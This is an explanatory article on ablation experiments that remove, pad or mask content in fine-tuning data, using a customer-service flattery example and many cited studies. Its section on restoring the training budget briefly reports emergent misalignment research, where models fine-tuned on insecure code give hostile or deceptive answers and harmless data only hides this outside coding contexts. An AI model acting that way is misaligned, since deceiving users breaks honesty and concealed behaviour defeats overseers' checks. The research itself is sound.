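# Removing or randomly padding content in fine-tuning data to find out what a model learns from it

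## What it means to censor a fine-tuning dataset

Censoring a fine-tuning dataset means removing chosen content from the training examples and fine-tuning a model on the edited data to find out what a model learns from that content. The researcher keeps the rest of the training run the same and compares the new model with one trained on the uncensored data. If the two behave differently, the cause is either the missing content or the edit itself. These can be hard to tell apart because removing content also changes the text in other ways. Cutting it makes the text shorter, and replacing it with random material of the same length adds something new.

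### Tokens, fine-tuning and the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (numerical weights) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues this process on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a response the developer wants. Nothing in the procedure marks which features of the response the developer cares about, so a dataset meant to teach a refund policy may also teach a tone of voice.

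For a response y of T tokens, the quantity that training tries to lower is the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y before t), summed over t = 1, …, T

Each term is a penalty that increases as the model's probability for the correct token decreases. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The factor mₜ is the loss mask. Training pushes the model towards producing token t in that context when mₜ = 1, but not when mₜ = 0, because the mask then multiplies the penalty by zero.

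Ordinary fine-tuning already masks the prompt from the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual setting, completion-only masking, which sets the loss to zero on every token outside the assistant's response. But Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that masked prompt tokens remain available to the model and affect both its predictions and its parameter updates.

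A fine-tuning run usually also contains another kind of padding, blank tokens that bring the sequences in a batch to equal length. Training code leaves these tokens out of the loss. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) therefore warns against using the end-of-text token as the blank, because the model would never learn when to stop. Random padding differs from these blanks in that it sits inside the response, and the model conditions on it like any other text.

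Every version of a dataset needs its own training run, which takes a lot of compute if each run updates all the parameters. Many researchers therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a pair of small matrices beside each large one. If a layer's frozen matrix W turns an input x into Wx, the adapted layer computes Wx + UVx, where V compresses the input to a few numbers (the rank) and U expands them again. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 64 trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that U usually starts at zero, so the adapter contributes nothing before the first update. This makes comparisons easier because every run starts from the same model.

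An adapter may not learn the same things from the data as full fine-tuning does. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on work at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that correctly configured LoRA adapters can match the performance of full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. But models that perform equally well could still differ in their side effects, so an effect found with an adapter is strictly a finding about adapters.

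### A running example

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on 1,000 customer-service dialogues, each with a 200-token response. Of these responses, 250 contain a 40-token passage that flatters the customer. The firm later notices that the model flatters people in conversations unrelated to customer service, and wants to know whether the flattering passages caused this.

The target content is the passage whose effect on the trained model is in question, whether it consists of words, steps or examples. S denotes the positions it occupies, which for simplicity are positions 81 to 120 in each of the 250 responses. The target content makes up 10,000 of the dataset's 200,000 response tokens, or 5%.

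These tokens affect the loss in two ways. They have their own loss terms, which train the model to produce flattery. They are also part of the context for the 80 tokens that follow them, and so affect another 20,000 terms. A model might therefore learn to write compliments, or it might learn that a sentence about a refund tends to follow one.

### Training without the target content

The researcher wants to know how the model would differ if the same training procedure had run on the same data without S. An experiment that answers this counterfactual question is usually called a data ablation. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining corpus, trains one model on a baseline dataset and another on a dataset with one change, keeps the architecture and training fixed, and gives both models the same tests. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) uses equal numbers of tokens from each version of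 its data. It trains two models per version, with different random seeds and different samples of the data, and compares the average scores. Both papers concern pretraining and decisions about whole corpora, but the same reasoning applies to a 40-token passage.

To put this in symbols, let A(D) be the model that training procedure A yields from dataset D, let D′ be the edited dataset, and let B be a score for the behaviour, such as the share of replies to new prompts that contain flattery. Then:

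effect of S = average of B(A(D)) − average of B(A(D′))

The averages are taken over repeated training runs because two runs can differ by chance. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorisation as a difference of the same form, between models trained with a given example and models trained without it, but its score measures performance on that example. For the flattery question, the score has to measure performance on something other than the training passages, because a model can clearly learn to repeat a passage it has seen 250 times.

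The ablation compares a model fine-tuned on the full data with one fine-tuned on the edited data, not the model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the starting model flatters in 5% of its replies, the model fine-tuned on the full data in 30%, and the model fine-tuned on the edited data in 12%. Fine-tuning on the full data added 25 percentage points. If the edit only removed the flattery, 18 of those points came from the passage and 7 from something else in the dialogues.

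An arm of the experiment is one version of the dataset together with the models trained on it. Everything else should match between arms. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained from the same base model with the same settings for every edit, and kept the examples in the same order so that reshuffling could not explain a difference. They wanted to change how often four models decline to answer unanswerable questions, and selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples they considered likely to affect this behaviour. Deleting those examples had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting their responses strongly shifted the behaviour towards that shown in the new responses. The choice of edit therefore matters, because testing only deletion might have suggested that the examples had little influence.

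Retraining is also a way to check less compute-intensive methods of tracing a behaviour to the training examples behind it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* matches behaviours to training examples by the similarity of the model's internal activations, then edits the dataset and retrains to test whether those examples caused the behaviour. In a test with a rank-64 adapter in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removing the examples scored as most responsible for a behaviour generally changed it no more than removing random ones.

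### One response in six versions

There are several ways to handle positions 81 to 120 when building a dataset "without S". They differ in what the model still receives as context and in what it is trained to produce. The table shows them on a shortened response, with the target content or its replacement in italics. The token counts are for the full-length example.

| Version | Response in the training data | Tokens | Mask on the italic part |
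|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The second charge was our mistake. *What a sharp eye you have!* I have refunded it today. | 200 | mₜ = 1 |
| Removal | The second charge was our mistake. I have refunded it today. | 160 | nothing left to mask |
| Random padding | The second charge was our mistake. *lamp ninth of coast 62 ravel ;* I have refunded it today. | 200 | 1 or 0 |
| Placeholder | The second charge was our mistake. *■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■* I have refunded it today. | 200 | 1 or 0 |
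| Swapped content | The second charge was our mistake. *Our Leeds shop opens at nine.* I have refunded it today. | 200 | 1 or 0 |
| Loss masking | The second charge was our mistake. *What a sharp eye you have!* I have refunded it today. | 200 | mₜ = 0 |

Removal cuts out the target content and joins the text on either side. The loss no longer includes the 40 flattering tokens, token 121 directly follows token 80, and the dataset shrinks to 190,000 response tokens. A researcher could also remove all 250 dialogues entirely, but that would cut 50,000 response tokens, 40,000 of which contain no flattery. The ablation would then measure the effect of the whole dialogues rather than the flattering passage.

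Random padding replaces the target content with random material of the same length. This also removes the flattering terms, but the later tokens keep their positions and now follow 40 tokens of noise. The researcher has to decide whether to include the noise in the loss. The model is trained to produce the noise if mₜ = 1, and only uses it as context if mₜ = 0. These are different edits, so a description of an experiment is incomplete if it doesn't state which one was used.

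A placeholder is a fixed symbol that replaces each censored token. A single placeholder can also replace the whole passage, which shortens the response to 161 tokens. Swapped content is fluent text from an unrelated training example. Unlike random tokens, it reads like language, but the model may learn from its meaning.

Loss masking leaves the text unchanged and sets mₜ = 0 on S. The 40 terms for the flattering tokens drop out of the loss, but the model is still trained to predict the 80 later tokens after a compliment. *DataShield* (2026), a method for dealing with risky fine-tuning data, excludes selected stretches of a response from the loss and keeps the input sequence unchanged. For a whole example, loss masking and removal are nearly equivalent. If every mₜ in a response is 0, the example contributes nothing to the loss and only takes up room in a batch. Luo and colleagues accordingly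 define deletion as giving an example a weight of zero. When only part of a response is masked, the two edits differ because later tokens are still conditioned on the masked text.

It also matters which side of the dialogue contains the target content. If the flattery had been in the customer's message, completion-only masking would already have excluded it from the loss, and masking it again would change nothing. The researcher would have to edit the text instead. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with made-up secrets, such as four-digit codes. They always kept the secret in the response but showed it, hid it or encoded it in the prompt. This choice strongly affected whether the model could recall the secret later.

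Published papers use different names for these edits, which makes the papers easy to misread. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares loss masking with what it calls removal, which replaces each unwanted token with a special symbol and masks the loss there. This is a placeholder edit, and it does not shorten the text. The paper also studies pretraining, with the aim of keeping medical knowledge out of a model. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) calls what should be masked "target content" and distinguishes masking in the loss from redaction in the text. But in its formula, a value of 1 marks a token left out of the loss, the reverse of the convention above.

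### Neighbouring experiments

In research on the internals of neural networks, ablation usually refers to changing the model rather than its training data. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) defines it as deleting a component of a model and observing the effect. This happens after training, and the model is not retrained. Such an experiment can show which components the flattering model relies on when it flatters, but not which dialogues led it to rely on them. Even the narrower inference is uncertain, because other components adjust to the deletion and part of the behaviour survives. In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) use ablation during fine-tuning. They suppress unwanted concepts inside the model to control what it learns, without changing the training data.

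Unlearning starts from a model that has already trained on the unwanted content. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) resets a random half of the neurons in the last layer of such a model, then repairs it with further fine-tuning in which the sensitive terms may serve as context but never as prediction targets. This takes far less compute than retraining from scratch. To find out where a model's flattery comes from, however, a researcher needs the retrained model, because an unlearned model that no longer flatters shows only that the behaviour can be suppressed.

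Finally, one can edit a prompt at test time and leave the parameters alone. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) compares this with training on edited data, removing nouns from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After training on data without nouns, RoBERTa-base, a small language model, scored 85.8 on intact test items and 77.7 on items without nouns. This training had recovered most of the performance that would otherwise be lost when test items lack nouns. Removing nouns from the examples in a prompt had no comparable effect. OLMo 3 32B, a much larger model, kept 72% of its above-chance performance on items without nouns, whether or not the five examples in its prompt had nouns. Editing a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for retraining, though it takes little compute.

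### The word "censorship"

Censoring a fine-tuning dataset differs from censoring in statistics because the researcher knows exactly what the missing passage was. In statistics, a censored observation is a value for which only a bound is known, such as the survival time of a patient who is still alive when the study ends.

In writing about language models, "censorship" mostly has its political sense. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, counts refusals, the omission of key terms, and vague or evasive answers as censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) distinguishes topics that all providers' models refuse from topics that one model refuses while others answer. These uses of the word describe the output of a finished model. Censoring a fine-tuning dataset means editing the data, and the resulting model may well output more text than the original.

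A few authors apply the word "censor" to data. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) objects to "pre-training censorship" because a model never exposed to undesirable material may fail to recognise it. This argument concerns models meant for use, so it has little force against a model trained only for comparison. The closest precedent is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which considers whether developers could censor dangerous knowledge from training data. Nobody seems to have a clear claim to coining the term for the experimental edit.

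*Connecting the Dots* also gives a reason to be cautious about any such edit. In one of its experiments, a model fine-tuned only on distances between "City 50337" and known cities could state that the city was Paris, though no document named it. A carrier is a feature of the data that can still teach a behaviour after the target content is removed. In the customer-service dialogues, the carrier might be a warm tone that runs through the other 160 tokens of the same responses, which an edit confined to positions 81 to 120 would leave unchanged.

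## Removing the target content

A researcher can remove a whole example, a passage or a single token, but a removal of any size also changes something about training besides the target content. For example, dropping all 250 flattering dialogues would remove the compliments and the warm tone around them, but also every refund policy and customer question in those dialogues.

### Three sizes of cut

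Suppose the firm trains for three epochs (passes over the dataset) in batches of 50 dialogues. Each batch produces one parameter update, or training step, so 1,000 dialogues give 20 steps per epoch and 60 in all. The table compares this run with three edited ones. In the last column, the firm deletes only four single-token words of praise from each passage. The bottom row holds if the code averages the loss over each response.

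| | Full data | Dialogues removed | Passages removed | Praise words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Response tokens | 200,000 | 150,000 | 190,000 | 199,000 |
| Share of response tokens removed | 0% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Training steps | 60 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Length of a formerly flattering response | 200 | none left | 160 | 196 |
| Weight of one token in that response | 1/200 | none left | 1/160 | 1/196 |

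Dropping whole dialogues removes five times as many tokens as the passages contain, and it can also shift the mix of topics. If 300 of the 1,000 dialogues concern billing and 200 of those contain flattery, dropping the flattering dialogues leaves 750, of which 100 concern billing, so billing's share falls from 30% to about 13%. A model that then flatters less when customers ask about a bill may do so only because it learned less about how the firm discusses bills.

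The 15 lost steps can affect the result on their own. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts giving hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They saved copies of each model during runs of about 40 steps and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Seven combinations of model and random seed became misaligned, and the last copy without misalignment came between step 8 and step 36. In two of the seven, it came at step 32 or later, so a run a quarter shorter would have ended before the misalignment appeared, whichever examples the researcher had left out.

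Cutting only the passage keeps all 1,000 dialogues and all 60 steps, but it has side effects on the 80 tokens after the cut. Most current models encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute position, so the main positional change is that the end of the response is 40 tokens closer to the customer's message.

A cut also changes the context for later tokens, and that effect is harder to dismiss. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) separates a token's role as a training target from its role as context. In its pretraining experiments, machine-generated text did less damage than random tokens when it served only as a target, but more when it served only as context. A cut removes both roles, so if flattery falls, it is unclear which one mattered.

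The cut also changes how much the remaining tokens count. The loss L is a sum, but training code usually averages it. If the code averages over each response, each of the 160 remaining tokens weighs 25% more, and the last 80 tokens supply half of the response's loss instead of 40%. If it averages over the whole batch, which typically shrinks from 10,000 tokens to 9,500, every token weighs about 5% more, including those in dialogues that never contained flattery. Two researchers who make the same cut but average the loss differently could therefore run slightly different experiments.

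Deleting single tokens changes the totals least but does the most damage to the language. Removing "sharp" from "What a sharp eye you have!" leaves "What a eye you have!", which is still recognisably a compliment but is ungrammatical. *Telegraph English* (2026), which is about shortening prompts rather than training data, lists other kinds of damage, such as pronouns without the nouns they refer to and numbers without their units.

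Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, shortened the worked solutions in fine-tuning data by deleting either whole steps or many single tokens, using three scoring methods to choose what to delete. The choice of method hardly affected accuracy when they deleted whole steps, but two of the methods caused accuracy to collapse when they deleted single tokens, especially in mathematics. At a deletion target of 30%, those two methods removed about 30% of the mathematical symbols, compared with 15% for the third, and most of the accuracy gap disappeared once the researchers protected the symbols. Damaging a few tokens can therefore do more harm than their number suggests, and a model trained on damaged sentences might flatter less only because it writes worse.

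### Restoring the training budget

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) uses "update budget" to mean the total number of parameter updates in a run. The firm's budget is 60 updates, and dropping 250 dialogues reduces it to 45. The firm can get back to 60 in several ways, but each introduces a new difference between the arms.

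The simplest way to keep training at 60 steps is to add a fourth epoch, since four passes over 750 dialogues in batches of 50 make 60 steps. But the model then sees each remaining dialogue four times instead of three, and repetition can change a model considerably. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions with a fixed budget of 51,200 updates. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17% on three difficult tests, while 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave 39%. The models that had seen more repetition were also much more likely to finish their answers. From two passes to four, which is closer to the firm's change from three to four, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 27.6%.

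Ordinary tests miss some effects of repetition. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained two copies of a model for 140 updates each on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other saw 4,480 solutions once. Both then solved about 95% of test problems. After a further epoch of unrelated instruction training, the first fell to 86.0% and the second stayed at 94.8%. A third copy, which saw the same few problems as the first but a new solution each time, also kept its accuracy, so the damage came from repeating texts, not from having few problems. About three passes did this model little harm, but two other models already broke down in one of the harsher tests.

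One extra epoch is therefore probably a modest change for the firm. If the cut had removed 900 of the 1,000 dialogues, the researcher would need 30 epochs to reach 60 steps, which would be a drastic change.

The researcher can also use smaller batches to take more steps without repeating the data more. With 37 or 38 dialogues per batch, 750 dialogues give 20 steps per epoch and 60 over three epochs. Each dialogue then has more influence on the update it is part of, and updates vary more. The model still processes 2,250 dialogues in total instead of 3,000.

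The passage cut leaves the number of steps unchanged but not the number of tokens, and the model would need about 63 steps to process as many response tokens as before. Pretraining studies avoid this conflict. *The FineWeb Datasets* used batches of about two million tokens regardless of which documents they contained, so equal numbers of tokens meant equal numbers of steps. The corpora were also large enough to supply about 28 billion tokens for a test run, so the researchers didn't have to choose between repeating data and shortening the run, as they would with most fine-tuning datasets.

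The third option is to add 250 new dialogues without flattery. This restores the number of steps and tokens and, with careful selection, the topics, but the model also learns from the new dialogues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Under ordinary prompts, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the prompt set up a coding context, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code grew. The harmless examples had suppressed the behaviour under ordinary prompts without removing it. New, businesslike dialogues could likewise suppress flattery learned from elsewhere in the data, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the drop to the removal.

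Developers often build this kind of substitution into their tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which half the data in every run comes from an established mixture and half from the source under test. The budget stays constant, so the result measures the source's value relative to whatever would otherwise have filled that half. This helps a developer choose between sources, but it doesn't show the effect of having no such data at all.

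Researchers can also shrink the comparison dataset instead of refilling the edited one. *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* (2025) sampled an enlarged dataset back down to its original size to test whether a method worked only because it added data. The firm could train another arm on the 750 dialogues left after dropping 250 at random, which is called a random-removal control. That arm would also run for 45 steps, but it would keep about 188 of the flattering dialogues. This control matches the training budget without repeating dialogues or adding new text, but the arms would still differ in topics unless the researcher matched those too.

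Skipping these precautions can produce a false result. In *Preserving the trace*, a study from the cloud-computing company Crusoe, Li and Debnath (2026) report that they had to retract an earlier finding. One way of selecting training examples had seemed better than another, but the two arms had received different amounts of data.

### What the cut itself can teach

Even with a matched budget, a model may learn things from the edited text that it would not have learned from the original. The most obvious cases come from abrupt joins. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class of 40 students, of whom 4 are absent. If a researcher deletes the step that calculates 40 − 4 = 36, the next step still multiplies 36 by 3/4, though nothing before it explains the 36. Fine-tuning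 on that text trains the model to produce an intermediate result without calculating it. Cui and colleagues therefore sometimes merge steps, writing (40 − 4) × 3/4, instead of deleting one. Merging adds new text, so the edit is no longer a pure removal.

In the customer-service data, the sentences on either side of the cut happen to fit together. Another response might continue, "That is exactly why I checked your account twice", where "that" refers to the customer's sharp eye. After the cut, "that" would refer to the firm's mistake, and the model would learn a slightly different reason for the agent's check.

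Cutting content may also teach the model to write shorter replies. If its replies shrink from 200 tokens to 160, they have less room for compliments, so the share containing flattery could fall even if the model is as inclined to flatter as before. However, models do not reliably copy the length of their training data. Lyu and colleagues found that models trained on shortened versions of brief solutions became more concise, while those trained on shortened versions of long solutions stayed wordy. According to *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025), models trained on reasoning with many tokens deleted could fall into loops, and most of their responses ran to the maximum length. The deletions had apparently removed tokens the models needed to reach a conclusion.

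The same short examples can affect two copies of one model differently. Sheikh trained the copies described above for twenty more updates on puzzles with bare answers. Afterwards, on maths problems, the copy that had seen its solutions repeatedly wrote a median of 103 tokens and solved 22.5%, while the copy that had seen each solution once wrote a median of 1,294 tokens and solved 94.8%.

Researchers should therefore measure the length of replies in every arm and let every reply finish. A token limit that cuts replies short penalises the arm that writes most. Li and Debnath at first put an untuned model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at about 74%. Its true score was 96.5%, and almost all of the difference came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply.

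### The empty slot

A cut can delete the contents of a field in the response but leave the field itself, which teaches the model to leave it empty. For example, if the firm's responses had a field labelled "Personal note" and the researcher deleted only the flattery inside it, the model would learn to write the label and nothing after it.

The best evidence for this effect comes from reasoning models, which write intermediate steps between an opening and a closing tag before they answer. Li and Debnath fine-tuned one of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on customers' messages to a bank, each labelled with one of 77 intents. The data contained no reasoning, but Qwen's chat template, which formats each dialogue as text for training, still inserted the two tags with nothing between them. In one example, this empty block made up three of the nine tokens in the loss. All of the model's replies contained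 reasoning between the tags before fine-tuning, and none did afterwards, whatever random seed or adapter rank the researchers used.

Crusoe sells the service that Li and Debnath used to generate reasoning for their other arms, so the result needs support from elsewhere, which Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) provide in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no reasoning blocks. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B produced complete, non-empty reasoning for 73% of the chemistry test questions. Afterwards it did so for none, but its accuracy rose from 29% to 54%, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed the loss of reasoning.

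Twist and colleagues also varied how the data represented the missing reasoning. When every training response contained an empty block, so did all of Qwen3-8B's chemistry replies. When the researchers left out the tags, none of its replies had a block. The choice also affected reasoning in other subjects. On GSM8K, valid reasoning fell from 98% to 60% after training with empty blocks, but only to 96% after training without tags. Llama-R1-8B showed the opposite pattern. It still reasoned in 71% of its chemistry replies after training with empty blocks, and in almost none after training without tags. Always deleting the block along with its contents doesn't avoid the problem, because the model can also learn to omit the block.

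*GRADE* (2026), a study of models that assess AI tutors, reports what looks like the same failure. With reasoning switched on after LoRA fine-tuning, one score fell from 0.72 to 0.22. The researchers inspected the output and found an empty reasoning chain.

If the loss on the empty block causes the collapse, masking those tokens should prevent it. In the chemistry experiment it largely did, and Qwen3-8B kept valid reasoning in 81% of its replies. But when Li and Debnath tried the same mask on GSM8K, valid reasoning stayed at zero. On the banking data, 99.4% of replies had text in the block, but it was nearly always just a copy of the answer. The loss on the empty block therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on answers without explanations may also damage reasoning, which would fit these results because only the chemistry responses contained explanations.

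Neither experiment removed reasoning from data that had contained it, but doing so would produce the same kind of training text and require the same choice about the tags.

### Which questions removal can answer

Removal works well for finding out what would happen if a firm did not use the data. A firm deciding whether to discard 250 dialogues would also lose their topics and 15 training steps, so the measured effect should include those losses. The firm should replace the lost steps in the experiment only if it would replace them in the real training run.

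In Li and Debnath's results, Qwen scored 93.3% on the bank's 77 intents after fine-tuning on labels alone and 83.3% after fine-tuning on labels with reasoning from larger models. On GSM8K, it scored 34.5% without the added reasoning and 94.5% with it. A developer could reasonably include the reasoning for GSM8K and leave it out for the bank's intents, as long as the list of intents will not change.

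Removal is much worse at showing whether the meaning of the missing content mattered. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 60 percentage points lower when trained without the reasoning than when trained with it. But it had scored 96.5% before any fine-tuning. In another arm, the researchers again left out the reasoning, but masked the empty block and added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Qwen then scored 96.0%. The 60-point gap therefore reflects an ability that training on bare answers suppressed, and is little evidence of what the model learned from the reasoning.

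The flattery experiment has the same weakness. If flattery falls from 30% to 12%, as in the earlier example, the model may have been learning from the compliments, but it may also have been learning to write replies that are 40 tokens longer, or the joins left by the cuts may have changed its style. If flattery stays at 30%, other content in the dialogues may be enough to sustain it. Researchers often face this problem when they remove the examples that an attribution method has singled out. Cutting a passage removes its meaning, its length and its place in the response all at once, so separating their effects requires another arm of the experiment in which something else fills those 40 positions.

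## Replacing the target content with random material

Filling positions 81 to 120 with random material keeps every response at its original length, but the model also learns from the filler. The model may learn to write noise, or learn less from the text that follows the noise. Noise can also regularise training, meaning it limits how much the model's predictions on new text worsen when training repeats the same examples.

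### Kinds of filler

The choice of filler depends on which properties of the missing passage the researcher wants to preserve. The last column of the table gives the average loss per filler token, if filler is included in the loss, once the model has learned whatever is predictable about that kind of filler. The figures are in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and assume a loss of 1 nat per token on ordinary text.

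| Filler | What it preserves | Average loss per filler token |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random tokens | Length | 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 |
| Random symbols of the same type | Length and format | 2.3 for digits |
| Shuffled words | Length and vocabulary | Depends on the words |
| Swapped content | Length, fluency and style | About 1 |
| Placeholder (one per token) | Length and position, with an obvious mark | Close to 0 |

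With uniform random tokens, every token in the vocabulary has the same chance of filling each position. The researcher should exclude special tokens such as the end-of-text marker, because a model trained on them might learn to stop in the middle of a response. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew their uniform random tokens only from the non-special vocabulary in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Converting the random tokens to text and tokenising it again can also change the length, because neighbouring fragments may merge or split. Inserting the token IDs directly avoids this.

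Random symbols of the same type work well as replacements when the target content has a fixed format. For example, replacing a five-digit order number with five random digits changes only the number and keeps the sentence grammatical. Experiments on reasoning traces corrupt digits in this way. A compliment has no fixed format, but a researcher could replace each adjective in it with a random adjective.

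Shuffling the words of the compliment might give "eye What have a you sharp!", which still contains "sharp" and "eye". A model could still learn to use those words before a refund, so this filler tests the effect of word order more than that of the passage. Drawing words at random from the whole dataset would avoid this, but the filler would no longer match the passage's vocabulary.

If the replacement text puts "Our Leeds shop opens at nine" in the middle of a response about a refund, the model may learn the opening hours, or it may learn to digress. The researcher also has to take the replacement text from responses that contain no flattery.

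A repeated placeholder symbol has no meaning to learn, but it is so regular that the model can predict it almost perfectly after the first occurrence. The model may then produce the symbol in its own replies.

### Noise to read and noise to write

During training, random material can be text the model reads, text it learns to produce, or both. Papers that mention "random tokens" differ on this, so it is worth checking how each one treats the corrupted positions.

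| Edit at positions 81 to 120 | What the model reads there | What the model learns to produce there |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding, mₜ = 1 | Noise | Noise |
| Random padding, mₜ = 0 | Noise | Nothing |
| Input-only replacement | Noise | The original compliment |
| Target-only replacement | The original compliment | Noise |

Only the two versions of random padding censor the compliment. Input-only replacement hides the compliment from the model when it predicts later tokens, but still trains the model to write it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* puts the same random tokens at the same positions in the input, the targets or both, so any difference between the trained models comes from where the random tokens were used.

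If the loss includes the padding, a quarter of the firm's training responses train the model to write noise at position 81. A model that fits the data well but can't predict which dialogues contain noise would start writing noise in about a quarter of its sampled replies. Those replies would have less room for compliments, as shorter replies would.

Generating test replies with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can hide this problem. The 0.25 probability of noise is spread over 50,000 tokens, so each gets 0.000005, and greedy decoding would almost never start a noisy stretch. A placeholder would get the whole 0.25 and might well appear.

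Setting mₜ = 0 on the padding avoids this. However, if the training code averages the loss over the unmasked tokens of each response, the remaining tokens gain as much weight as they would if the target content were removed.

### The loss on noise

Suppose the researcher draws each filler token afresh and uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens. The draw doesn't depend on the context, so no prediction can do better than chance. If the model gives token v the probability p(v), the average loss is:

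average loss = −(1/V) Σ log p(v), summed over the vocabulary, which is at least log V

The model reaches the minimum loss per random token, log V, only when it gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that minimum is about 10.8 nats. Forty such tokens add about 433 nats to a response whose other 160 tokens contribute 160 nats, so the filler is 20% of the response's tokens but about 73% of its loss. Across all 1,000 dialogues, the filler is 5% of the tokens and 36% of the loss. Random digits have a minimum loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats each, and 40 of them would make up about 37% of a padded response's loss.

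At the start of fine-tuning, the loss on random tokens is above 10.8 nats per token because a pretrained model predicts language. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* reports that a version of GPT-2-large had an average loss of 17.4 nats on single random tokens in ordinary text, compared with 4.0 on the tokens they replaced. The smaller GPT-2-medium had a loss of 13.6 nats per token on stretches of 32 random tokens, which are more like the firm's padding. A model can reduce this loss to 10.8 nats by learning when to stop predicting language, so some of the early updates in the firm's run would teach it to do this.

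Noise nevertheless has less influence on training than its share of the loss suggests. A training step depends on the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each quantity the model computes. For the last of these quantities, the output scores, the gradient is easy to derive. The model turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u

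The loss on the actual token y is −log p(y), which equals −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(u)). Differentiating this with respect to the score of token v gives:

gradient for v = p(v) − 1 if v is the actual token, and p(v) if it is not

The gradient for the token scores is the list of predicted probabilities minus a one-hot target, which has 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others. Training moves each score opposite to its gradient, so the actual token's score rises and the other scores fall.

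No entry in this gradient can exceed 1 in size, however large the loss. An ordinary token with a loss of 1 nat has a probability of about 0.37, so the gradient for its own score is −0.63. For a noise token when the model's prediction is uniform, that gradient is almost exactly −1. The noise token's loss is nearly eleven times as large as the ordinary token's, but its gradient is only about 1.6 times as large. If every ordinary token had a loss of exactly 1 nat, the filler would account for about 28% of the total size of these gradients in a padded response. This is a rough measure, because the effect on the model's parameters also depends on its internal activations.

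Once a model has learned to predict noise uniformly, the gradients from fresh noise also tend to cancel, so they don't change the model in any consistent direction. Suppose the noise is random digits and the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1. The gradient for the score of 7 is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 when the next digit is 7, and 0.1 when it is any other digit. Since 7 comes up a tenth of the time, the average is 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. The same holds for a vocabulary of any size V. If the model gives token v a probability of p(v), the average gradient for that token's score is p(v) − 1/V, which is zero when p(v) = 1/V.

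Noise tokens still add some randomness to each update. One of the firm's batches holds about 500 of them. If they all acted on the same scores, their combined effect would typically be about √500, or 22, times that of one token. The direction of this effect differs from batch to batch, so it makes the updates less precise without teaching the model anything in particular.

### Fixed and fresh filler

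The cancellation depends on drawing new noise each epoch. If the researcher generates the filler once and stores it in the dataset, the model trains on the same noise every time. For example, if a fixed sample of 20 digits contains four 7s, the average gradient for 7 at the uniform prediction is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and every epoch pushes the score of 7 up again.

When the filler is fixed, the model can usually bring its loss below log V, because each filler token has its own context. For example, position 90 of one response always follows the same customer message and the same nine noise tokens. If the digit there is 7, the gradient for its score is −0.9 in the first epoch and stays negative in every later one, until the model predicts 7 with certainty. A model that memorises the filler can bring its loss close to zero.

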